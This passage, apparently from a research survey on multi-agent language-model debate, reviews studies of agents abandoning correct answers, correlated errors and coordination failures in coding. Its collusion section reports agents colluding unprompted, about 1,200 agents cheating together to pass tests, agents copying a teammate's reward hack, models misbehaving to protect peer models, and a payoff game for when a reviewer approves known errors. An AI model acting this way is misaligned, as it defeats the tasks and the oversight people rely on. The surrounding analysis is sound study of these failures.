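Choi and colleagues describe the accuracies they measured as essentially flat, which somewhat understates the losses. In their 2025 tests with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the average agent's accuracy barely changed between rounds 1 and 5 on four of seven benchmarks, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The first exchange may have lowered accuracy more, since single copies working alone averaged 81% on arithmetic, compared with 54% after that exchange, in round 1. Formatting could explain part of this drop. Changing how software extracted the final answer from the text moved a single agent's score on one set of maths problems from 66% to 87%, so some apparent switches from right to wrong may be answers that the software misread.

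The researchers also tried a version in which an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, average accuracy across the seven benchmarks was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary debate. The difference overstates how much accuracy is lost when agents give up correct answers, because agents with wrong answers got a new attempt every round and kept any correct answer they reached. This version also requires knowing the right answer in advance.

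Much less follows from the theorem when agents have different evidence. In the rounding example, A gives the correct rule an average probability of 62.5% after reading the specification. If it also learns what is in the logs and updates properly, that average rises to 87%. The martingale arises because agents count answers without learning anything new, so it doesn't limit what they can achieve by exchanging evidence. It also differs from Hanson's result that an agent should expect its partner's next number to equal its own. Hanson averages over every state the agent thinks possible, whereas Choi and colleagues average over debates on a question with a fixed right answer.

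### What tips the balance

Two papers from early 2026 change one part of the counting model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents state their confidence and give confident answers more weight. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are right more often. The third row of the table above is an extreme case of this, and the fourth row shows what happens if the confident answers are wrong.

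Because language models tend to be overconfident, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. Debates between the trained agents beat a plain majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6 points. The training also rewarded correct answers, which alone could have improved the results. When both versions received that reward, the one also trained on confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by a point or less.

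Their other change was to start with more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking the five that differed most. The share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. In the mathematical model, this improves the starting point but not what happens afterwards, since the beliefs still form a martingale. The proof also assumes that having more distinct answers never lowers the chance of success, which is much of what needs to be shown. Without this change, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

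Liu and colleagues add what they call private critique, meaning an agent's own judgement after reading the others' arguments. Suppose the agent with counts of 2 and 1 hears a peer who is right two times in three, then adds one count for whichever answer its own review supports. If the review picks the right answer 90% of the time, the expected belief rises to 71%. If it does so half the time, the belief falls to 63%. In general, the expected change in one round is

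δ/(S + C),

where S is the agent's total count before the round and C is the number of counts it adds. The remaining term, δ, is the expected number of counts that the review adds to the right answer, minus the number it would add if it merely followed the agent's existing belief. If the agent judges arguments no better than it answers questions, δ is zero and debate doesn't help.

The gains also shrink, because each new count matters less as the total grows. With δ held at 0.23, as in the first case, three rounds would add about 4.7, 3.3 and 2.6 points. Over the same rounds, the agents' answers become more alike and the final vote loses value. Liu and colleagues suggest these two effects together explain why debates often peak early and then get worse.

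### Wrong messages to agents with their own evidence

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (September 2026) is the closest test of what happens to A and B, because the agents receiving messages had enough evidence to answer on their own. GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer with its reasoning. A second agent received this message, along with the relevant passages or database description, and gave the final answer. The 750 tasks came from five datasets: BIRD (writing database queries), DROP (reading comprehension), and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA (questions that require facts from several passages).

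The researchers tested five receivers with and without the sender's message: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. They counted a receiver as able to solve a task alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without the message. Adding the message made the answer wrong on 297 of 2,667 such tasks, or 11%. The rate ranged from under 2% to 32%, and was highest when Kimi K2.6 wrote database queries. In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers checked, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer.

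The 11% includes tasks where the message was right, so it understates how readily receivers followed a wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini as the receiver, the study reports what happened after wrong messages on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Wrong messages | Copied the error, couldn't solve the task alone | Copied the error, could solve the task alone | Ignored the error and was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
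| BIRD | 92 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| LBMusique | 70 | 66% | 6% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| DROP | 22 | 86% | 9% | 0% |

In 6% to 23% of cases, the receiver could have solved the task but copied the error. Most of the other wrong messages concerned tasks it couldn't solve anyway. Among the tasks it could solve, it had the right documents but still followed the wrong message in about 37 of 83 cases, or 45%. This estimate is based on rounded percentages and may be off by a few cases.

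The messages also helped a lot, and for receivers with their own evidence, the help and harm nearly cancelled out on average. The net effect depended on the receiver. On LBMusique, messages improved GPT-4o-mini by 8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 10 or 11, but they made Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus worse by 5 to 10 points. Those three could solve more of the questions alone, so they had more correct answers to lose when paired with a weaker partner.

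### What the receivers were following

The study included several controls that help separate the four kinds of switch.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call the message "unverified tool output", or give no source | Deference to a teammate | No significant difference |
| Make the receiver answer before it reads the message | Skipped work | Receivers still gave up right answers |
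| Give the receiver another attempt without a message | Random changes of answer | GPT-4o-mini lost 2 right answers on BIRD, compared with 17 when it saw the message |
| Rewrite the message to support the opposite conclusion | Whether the answer follows the message | With messages that were originally right, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 96% to 57% |

The result for the source label is surprising, since a model that defers to its partner should be affected by whether a message came from that partner. The receivers seem to have given weight to an answer because it was presented to them, regardless of its source. The evidence for this is strongest for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, because the other comparisons had too few cases to rule out a modest effect of the label.

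Rewriting a message changes its reasoning as well as its conclusion, so the researchers also tried changing only the final answer in correct messages and at most one sentence stating it. Most of the reasoning still supported the original answer, and a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch. On questions they had answered correctly on their own, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 each switched to the wrong answer in about 25% of cases on LBMusique and 11% to 13% on HotpotQA. Kimi K2.6 did so in 2% to 6%. When writing database queries, the three models together switched once in 113 cases.

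There is also evidence that agents can update more rationally. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for LBMusique, even its wrong ones raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 10 points overall. They lowered its score by 23 points on the 18 questions it could solve alone, but raised it by 19 on the 69 it couldn't. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini picked it out despite the wrong conclusion. So the same model can extract useful facts from some wrong messages and copy the mistakes in others.

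The written reasoning shows how an agent can give up a correct answer while it still has the evidence for it. One question asked when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the passages listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. Answering alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose 2010. After reading a message that gave the answer as 2005, it quoted only the league win and called it the most recent. Another question asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*. Answering alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 named the actress's husband, Laurence Olivier, but after reading a message that gave the answer as "Rhett Butler", it took the question to be about the character.

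Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 and found that in nearly all of them, the model cited relevant evidence before following the wrong message. GPT-4o-mini wrote almost no reasoning in 76% of its switches, and GPT-5.4 in 87%, even though the prompt asked for it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the traces are weaker evidence than the controls.

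This experiment was a one-way handoff, not a debate, so the receiver couldn't ask questions or object. The receiver's own documents were also sufficient, so it could safely have ignored the message. A's position is harder because the specification alone points to the less likely rule, and A can't tell from the specification whether it needs B's help.

### Debates in which everyone saw the same evidence

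Most other studies of capitulation give all the agents the same evidence, but they can still show when agents give way. In 2025, Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions, though many of the differences were small. The largest drop was from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions, in a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents.

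Agents in these groups switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. If they had only been deferring sensibly to the majority, groups of mostly accurate agents should have shown the opposite. For example, if three agents each have a two-in-three chance of answering a two-option question correctly, a given agent is twice as likely to be wrong when the other two are right as to be right when the other two are wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to weak groups, where the majority is often wrong.

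Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues wondered whether the models were trying to please, and tried a remedy from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They told the agents to maximise a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

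In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested the same suspicion by prompting Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents to be more or less agreeable. The eight personas ranged from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. When two Llama agents without personas began with one right and one wrong answer to a commonsense question, they failed to agree on the right one 86% of the time. That figure includes pairs that still disagreed after five rounds, so it doesn't measure how often the agent with the right answer gave it up.

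Across the commonsense debates, agents that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for echoing others, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5-mini assigned the echoing scores and was told to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. The two measures therefore overlap, and the correlation doesn't show that agreeableness caused the errors.

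The personas made little difference. On commonsense questions, the accuracy of two Qwen agents ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations, and was lowest when both were peacemakers. For one Qwen agent and one Llama agent, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that a mix of personas works best, but differences this small, picked from dozens of combinations, are weak support for any particular mix.

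Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to study how majorities affect debating agents. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who can do either. Teams of models such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite assigned roles to the characters, argued about one character at a time, revised their answers and voted. Majority pressure made agents less likely to correct an error independently, but the more effective teams could overturn wrong majorities. The strength of the individual models and the variety within the team mattered most to how well a team did.

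Letting agents see each other's confidence helped little in these puzzles, which seems to conflict with the gains that Zhu and colleagues report. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues used the models' own untrained confidence. In one of their teams, the best solver, a version of GPT-5-mini, had low reported confidence, while the weakest, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, had medium. Weighting that team's answers by confidence would have favoured the wrong agent, as in the fourth row of the counting example.

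### Which causes fit

An agent is more likely to give up a correct answer when it is outnumbered, but that can't be the whole explanation. The receivers in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* heard from a single agent and still gave up correct answers. When A and B are the only agents on a task, neither can be outnumbered, so they would have to give up a correct answer for some other reason.

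Confident wording may contribute to an agent giving up a correct answer. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent stated a true answer calmly, another stated a false one with confidence and emotion, and a model acting as judge often chose the false one. Because the judge was choosing between other agents' answers, the experiment doesn't show that an agent would give up its own. Confident wording also isn't necessary for a switch, since the small edits in the upstream-message experiments caused agents to switch answers while leaving the tone almost unchanged.

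The most popular explanation is that models are trained to please users, but the evidence for this is indirect. If models had learned to avoid contradicting people, and treated other agents as people, then labeling a message as tool output should have made them less likely to follow it. It didn't, at least on HotpotQA. The payoff prompt and the troublemaker personas also had little effect. Training may still have made models inclined to accept whatever text they receive, in a way that prompts and labels don't change. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which none of these studies did.

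A weak ability to judge arguments fits more of the results. It explains why DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 could cite the right passage and still follow the wrong message. It would also explain why the kind of error mattered. When researchers injected conflicting answers into HotpotQA messages, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of those answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 followed from 45% to 9%, and the share for Kimi K2.6 from 15% to 1%. The same request made no significant difference to how often the models followed errors that the sender had made naturally, which were presumably more plausible. Solving a problem and noticing what is wrong with someone else's solution are evidently different skills, and in Liu and colleagues' model, debate improves an agent's answers only if the agent has the second.

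GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 may give up correct answers because they don't try to compare them with the message they receive. Making a receiver answer first ensures that it does the task, but not that it then compares its answer with the message. A model that writes almost nothing before switching may have skipped that comparison. If it did, being good at such comparisons wouldn't help it.

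## Collusion, incentives and shared sources of error

Suppose A and B each earn a bonus for finishing the billing function today. The existing code rounds half up, so keeping that rule takes no more work, while switching to half to even means a rewrite and a missed deadline. The agents compare the specification with the logs, see that half to even is better supported, and settle on half up anyway. The agents in the previous section's studies gained nothing by giving up right answers, but A and B gain from their mistake, so better evidence won't change their decision.

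### What counts as collusion

This is *collusion*, in which agents jointly settle on an outcome that serves their rewards at the expense of the task. "Rewards" here means any goals the agents act on, whether they come from training, a prompt or a payment rule. A and B could also agree on half up in three other ways, but only collusion requires a joint interest in the wrong outcome.

| How they come to agree on half up | What would break up the agreement |
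|---|---|
| *Collusion*: both know the logs favour half to even, but half up earns them the bonus | Paying the bonus only for the correct rule |
| *Deference*: B adopts A's answer because A gave it | Hiding A's answer from B |
| *Coincident error*: B misreads its logs, and the mistake happens to match A's answer | A reader that doesn't make B's mistake |
| *Reliance on one source*: B skips the logs and reads A's specification, which is out of date | A second document with a separate origin |

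Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, give a formal version. Let F be the team's score on its task, x* the choices the team makes in normal operation, and x the choices it makes when a group of two or more agents coordinates. The group is Δ-collusive if

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ.

That can't be the whole definition, because two agents that misread the same file would also lower the score. So Nakamura and colleagues add a goal G that the group has for itself, and describe each member as maximising

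(1 − λ)F + λG.

An agent with λ = 0 pursues only the task, and one with λ = 1 ignores it. Collusion is *unprompted* if the instructions set λ to zero but the agents behave as if it were higher. Researchers can't measure λ directly in a language model, so they infer it from messages and choices.

Cheating can spread through a team without collusion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule. Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 94% broke the rule after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Each agent could gain from cheating whatever the others did, so they needed no joint plan. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

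One agent can also protect another without any agreement between them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. A reviewer with this tendency might approve its partner's bad work.

### A reviewer who can approve or check

A simple game shows when approving a partner's work pays better than checking it. B has written the function and A reviews it. A can approve it unread or check it first. Agreement pays A an amount b, and checking costs c. B's work contains an error with probability e. If A approves an error, an auditor looks at it with probability q and fines A an amount L. Assume for now that checks and audits always find the error, and that A forgoes b whenever it objects. A's expected payoffs are

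- approve unread: b − eqL
- check: (1 − e)b − c

Checking therefore pays only when

qL > b + c/e.

With b = 1, c = 0.1, e = 0.2 and L = 10, the right side is 1.5, so the auditor must look at more than 15% of approved errors. At 10%, A expects 0.8 from approving and 0.7 from checking. At 20%, A expects only 0.6 from approving and still expects 0.7 from checking.

A second threshold matters if A learns of an error without checking for it, for example because B mentions it. A then gains nothing by objecting and b − qL by approving, so it approves a known error whenever the audit rate is below 10%. If B also earns b from agreement, both agents gain and this is collusion. Between 10% and 15%, A would report an error it knew about but would not look for one. This harms the task too, although the agents are not colluding.

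A reviewer has more reason to approve everything without checking when its partner is more accurate, although its approvals then do less damage. If B errs only 2% of the time, c/e rises from 0.5 to 5, and the auditor must examine more than 60% of approved errors to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. Below an error rate of about 1.1%, even auditing everything wouldn't be enough with these payoffs.

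Changing what A can earn b for helps more than adding audits. If A also receives b for a justified objection, the condition becomes qL > c/e, and the required audit rate drops from 15% to 5%. Someone then has to verify the objections, because otherwise A can earn b by inventing them.

If A's check finds only half of the errors, the required audit rate rises from 15% to 20%, provided the auditor still finds every error. Suppose instead that the auditor misses exactly the errors that A misses, perhaps because both run on the same model. The required rate is still 20%, and A still has a reason to check. But one function in ten is wrong and passes both checks, so no fine is imposed for those errors.

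The game shows what behavior a payment rule would encourage in an agent that responds to payment. Current models may not respond this way. When Wynn and colleagues told debating agents that right answers earned a payoff, the agents gave up right answers about as often as before.

### When rewards for winning keep knowledge apart

A developer worried about easy agreement might instead reward agents for winning arguments, but that creates the opposite danger. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) analyses this danger mathematically, without experiments, and distinguishes three regimes. In the first, both models have the same knowledge and debate adds nothing. In the second, one model has access to a better answer than the other can find. In the third, which Young calls compositional, the best answer requires knowledge from both.

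Young's formula for the advantage of debate comes from geometry. The answers a model can express form a flat space, and the standard for a good answer is an arrow of length 1. The model's best score is the length of the arrow's shadow on its space. Let K be the best score of the better model, and η the length of the part of the arrow that only the other model's knowledge can reach. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the best combined score as √(K² + η²), and the advantage of debate is

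Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 when η is 0.1, but 0.2 when η is 0.6. On this account, the benefit of debate is almost zero when there is little private knowledge, and it grows much more than proportionally as private knowledge increases.

The right angle comes from assuming linear scoring, where each piece of knowledge earns credit on its own. Young defends this as an approximation near a particular good answer. It fails for pieces of knowledge that are worth more together than separately, such as the two facts in the units example. Neither agent can do better than a coin flip alone, so both have a private score of zero. Under linear scoring, two models that score zero alone also score zero together, but A and B can settle the question with one sentence. For the compositional example, Young drops linear scoring and scores an answer by the weaker of its two parts.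 In the example meant to illustrate one-sided knowledge, the best answer also needs both models' private knowledge, so the example doesn't isolate the second regime.

The formula also assumes that the debaters combine what they know. Young uses a game to examine whether they would. Each agent either shares its best private information or holds it back and argues for its own position. The answer scores R if both share, P if both hold back, and S if only one shares, where R is the highest and S the lowest. Each agent's payoff is that score, plus a bonus λ if it held back. A chooses first, and B sees A's choice before making its own.

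Take R = 1.0, P = 0.7 and S = 0.2.

1. If A holds back, B does too, because 0.7 + λ is always more than 0.2.
2. If A shares, B gets 1.0 by sharing and 0.2 + λ by holding back. B shares as long as λ is below 0.8.
3. A foresees this. While λ is below 0.8, sharing brings A 1.0 and holding back brings it 0.7 + λ. So A shares only if λ is below 0.3.

The threshold is R − P, or 0.3. With a bonus of 0.5, B would have shared its evidence if A had shared first, but A withholds its evidence and the answer scores 0.7 instead of 1.0.

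The result depends on A being certain how B will reply. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will reciprocate, sharing is worth 0.92 on average, and the threshold for the bonus drops from 0.3 to 0.22. If A puts the chance below 62.5%, it should hold back even with no bonus. Language-model agents often leave out facts that would help the group, so a partner has some reason for doubt. Young accepts that trained debaters may not find the ideal strategies, and that a real judge may fail to recognise a good combined answer.

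The form of the bonus matters even more. In Young's game, both agents can collect it at once. With λ = 0.5, each gets 1.2 when both hold back and 1.0 when both share, so both prefer the worse answer. This is closer to collusion than to competition, in which one side wins at the other's expense. If A's bonus came out of B's payoff and B's out of A's, each would get only 0.7 when both held back, and A would keep sharing until the bonus reached 0.8. The game shows that a reward for holding back can stop agents from combining knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary rewards for winning than the threshold suggests.

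### How far agents collude unprompted

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in teams that had to divide up work such as software tickets or hospital transfers. They gave two agents on each team a private channel, without telling them to favour themselves, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. For each agent, they measured how much it lost relative to the best choice open to it. The pair's advantage was how much less it lost than its teammates did.

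| | Pair gained an advantage | Messages looked clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Told to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the top row are weak evidence. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some advantage by luck, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The pair also had more capacity to exchange information than its teammates. In one unprompted exchange, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra capacity, and that they infer collusion from behaviour, not intent. They also found that some agents planned in their messages to collude but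 then often chose ordinary actions.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues found clearer signs in *More than Independent* (November 2026). They gave copies of one model a quiz, a space they could all write to, and a rule against sharing answers. Each copy's notes held half of the answers. Across five open models, a copy used another copy's note to get a missing answer right in 17% of possible cases with two copies and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

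The rule lowered sharing in 8 of 14 models in groups of 16, but didn't prevent it. Claude Opus 4.6 shared answers in 55% of cases when the prompt didn't state the rule, and never when it did. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever shared answers either way, and more capable models did not collude more.

These copies passed on facts that others lacked, which agents in hidden-profile tasks often fail to do. This was collusion only because the quiz forbade it. Every copy lacked half of the answers, so all of them stood to gain from sharing. But a copy gained nothing in that round by posting an answer, and the experiment doesn't establish whether it expected anything in return.

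Outside the laboratory, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together in July 2026, unprompted, to get passing scores by cheating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Tan and colleagues describe agents making about 17,000 edits to a public wiki in May and June 2026, mainly to help one another with their tasks. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed.

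Unprompted collusion has therefore happened on a large scale, among agents that shared the goal of passing a test. None of these cases involved two partners with different files that had the right answer and agreed on a wrong one. For a pair like A and B, collusion is a possibility to design against, but there is much more direct evidence that models make the same mistakes without colluding.

### Mistakes that models have in common

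Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked among the wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
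| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models evaluated on Helm, one from Google and one from Writer, have no publicly stated connection but gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

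Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed the random baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. Errors in the answer key could also raise the measured agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

How much an agreement between two models tells us depends on how often both are wrong at once, as well as how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, and they choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 of those 4. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of them, they agree on 72 right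 answers and 7.2 wrong ones, so they are right only 91% of the time when they agree. An agreed answer is then more than four times as likely to be wrong, although each model is still right on 80 questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both effects in one measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

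κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict. For two models that are each 90% accurate on ten-option questions, observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of about 0.47. Observed agreement uses the probabilities each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. On two benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy, so more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

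Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks, but it is what one would expect if judges overlook mistakes they would make themselves. If they do, an auditor that resembles the reviewer would produce the blind spot in the approve-or-check game.

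These measurements cover models from 2025 or earlier, and every model saw the same questions. Agents with different files have fewer occasions to make the same mistake. Dividing the documents, as InfoDelphi does, protects against one misleading document, but not against a tendency to misread that all the agents share.

### One source counted twice

Agreement is also worth less when two agents have relied on the same document. Suppose both read the same specification and each becomes 90% sure, or 9 to 1, that the rule is to round half up. Treating their opinions as independent would multiply the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If both have read it correctly, they should still be only 90% sure, because the document is their only evidence. Another reader can catch a misreading, but can't tell from the document alone whether it is out of date.

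Two agents can't tell from their probabilities alone how much their evidence overlaps. An agent that receives "90%" from its partner needs to know where the number came from before it can combine that number with its own.

A judge can also be misled when it knows the source of the reports it reads. Hu, He and colleagues, in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), had five separately run analysts read the same feed of posts and decide whether it supported a claim. The posts were true but did not establish the claim. Depending on the group of models, a majority of the analysts accepted such claims in 59.6% to 75.0% of cases. A judge that saw the feed and all five reports accepted them in 57.7% to 69.5%. The analysts had no stake in the claims and didn't talk to one another, but all five reports rested on the same posts, so their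 agreement gave the judge no evidence beyond the feed.

Even agents that reason perfectly about each piece of evidence can mislead one another by what they choose to pass on. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 100 honest agents that update by Bayes' rule and want to inform each other. Each starts with one piece of evidence of known reliability. When two agents meet, one passes on its most reliable pieces, up to a fixed number, and mixes evidence for and against a claim in proportion to its belief. An agent that is 80% sure of the claim sends about four pieces in favour for every one against.

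When the agents met at random, a higher limit on the number of pieces of evidence helped the whole group find the truth. When they mostly met others who already agreed with them, a higher limit could split the group into two confident camps. This did the most harm to agents that had started on the wrong side, because they kept receiving evidence for their mistaken view. According to the study's regression, a higher limit stopped helping these agents once the preference for like-minded partners was about one standard deviation above average. Some sharing was still better on average than none.

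This sorting doesn't arise between two agents that can talk only to each other. It would arise in a larger team if A, which favours half up, could choose its own reviewer and picked one that also favoured half up. The simulated agents also ignored how the sender had selected each piece of evidence. A receiver that knew its partner was 80% sure of half up would expect mostly supporting evidence from it, and could ask for the strongest piece against half up.

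## Two agents writing one program

Agents that disagree about code have an advantage over agents that disagree about a forecast, because someone can run the code. But running it settles only what the tests check, and programmers mean at least three different things by a correct implementation. They may mean that it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't see while they work, that it meets the written specification, or that it does what the user wanted.

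### Three ways to be correct

Suppose a company needs a function to clean up a list of usernames before it emails a newsletter. The specification reads "Return the list without repeated strings", and the list is zoe, adam, Zoe.

| Standard | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| The written specification | All three names in any order, because "zoe" and "Zoe" are different strings |
| A hidden test that compares the output with its author's solution, which also sorts the list | Zoe, adam, zoe, in exactly that order |
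| The user's wish that nobody gets the newsletter twice | One entry for Zoe and one for Adam |

A function that leaves the list unchanged meets the specification but fails the test, and Zoe gets two emails. No function can satisfy both the test and the user, because one requires three names and the other requires two.

Suppose agent A has read the specification and agent B has read a complaint from a customer who got two copies. A is right that the specification treats "zoe" and "Zoe" as different, and B is right that the user wants them merged. If they exchange only verdicts, each will think the other has made a mistake. They can pool their evidence once they agree to ask what the user wants. The specification is then also evidence of what the user wants, though probably weaker than the complaint.

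Real benchmarks have the same problem. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited CooperBench, a set of 652 tasks in which two agents add features to the same program. They judged 183 of the tasks unfit for scoring, mostly because the hidden tests contradicted the written description or required something it left open. In one task, a parameter is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the tests. In another, the description specifies support for JSON and CSV, but the tests also require YAML.

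In the image library Pillow, the descriptions of two features contradict each other. One requires a read-only file to stay read-only when someone saves it under a new name, while the other requires the new file to be writable by default. An agent that has seen just one description would have no reason to suspect a conflict. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single joint solution passes the tests for all the features the benchmark groups together. So a solution can apparently pass the tests here without meeting both descriptions.

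### One class, two authors and no conversation

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) measured how much worse two agents do when they can't talk. In each of 51 tasks, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python class, which bundles data with the functions that use it, called methods. The agents wrote alternate methods, and software pasted the halves together. One agent had instructions to store all data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by a key. Code written for one structure usually breaks on the other.

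Neither agent saw the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. For comparison, a single agent that saw the constructor and had no such instructions wrote the whole class. Chacón Sartori repeated this with four versions of the specification, each less detailed than the last. The scores are the average share of tests the class passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
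|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't mention data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A full description might tell the agents to add a job to "the job_listings list", while the simplified one has only "Publish positions". With the full description, both agents tended to use a list regardless of their instructions. The gap between one agent and two stayed at 30 to 35 points throughout, so detail helped a single agent about as much as a pair. Results were similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, where scores fell from 61% to 25% for two agents and from 87% to 55% for one as the descriptions lost detail.

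Two agents could do worse because they had to coordinate or because they couldn't see the constructor. To separate these, Chacón Sartori showed or hid the constructor in both arrangements, on 50 tasks. These are averages over the four specifications:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

The full drop, from the top left to the bottom right, is 31 points. Chacón Sartori attributes about 16 points to coordination and 11 to hidden information, and the other 4 arise because each problem makes the other worse. He concludes that coordination matters more, but how much more depends on which change is counted first. If hiding the constructor is counted first, it accounts for 11 points and dividing the work accounts for the other 20. If dividing the work is counted first, it accounts for 16 points and hiding the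 constructor for 15, so the two are almost equal.

The 16 points also include the effect of the imposed preferences. Even with the constructor in view, one agent was told to use lists and the other to use dictionaries, so at least one often had instructions that didn't fit the code. A single agent with the same unsuitable instructions might also lose points, but the study didn't include that control.

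In a repair experiment on 53 tasks, a third agent tried to merge two incompatible halves of a program, which two other agents had written from only the methods' names and inputs. Some of the merging agents also got a report from software that looked for conflicts, such as one half using a list where the other used a dictionary.

| What the merging agent had | No conflict report | With conflict report |
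|---|---|---|
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% | 82.3% |

The report showed where the halves disagreed but not which one was right, so it isn't surprising that it didn't help. With the full specification it may have done harm, but a 7-point difference in one run of 53 tasks is weak evidence.

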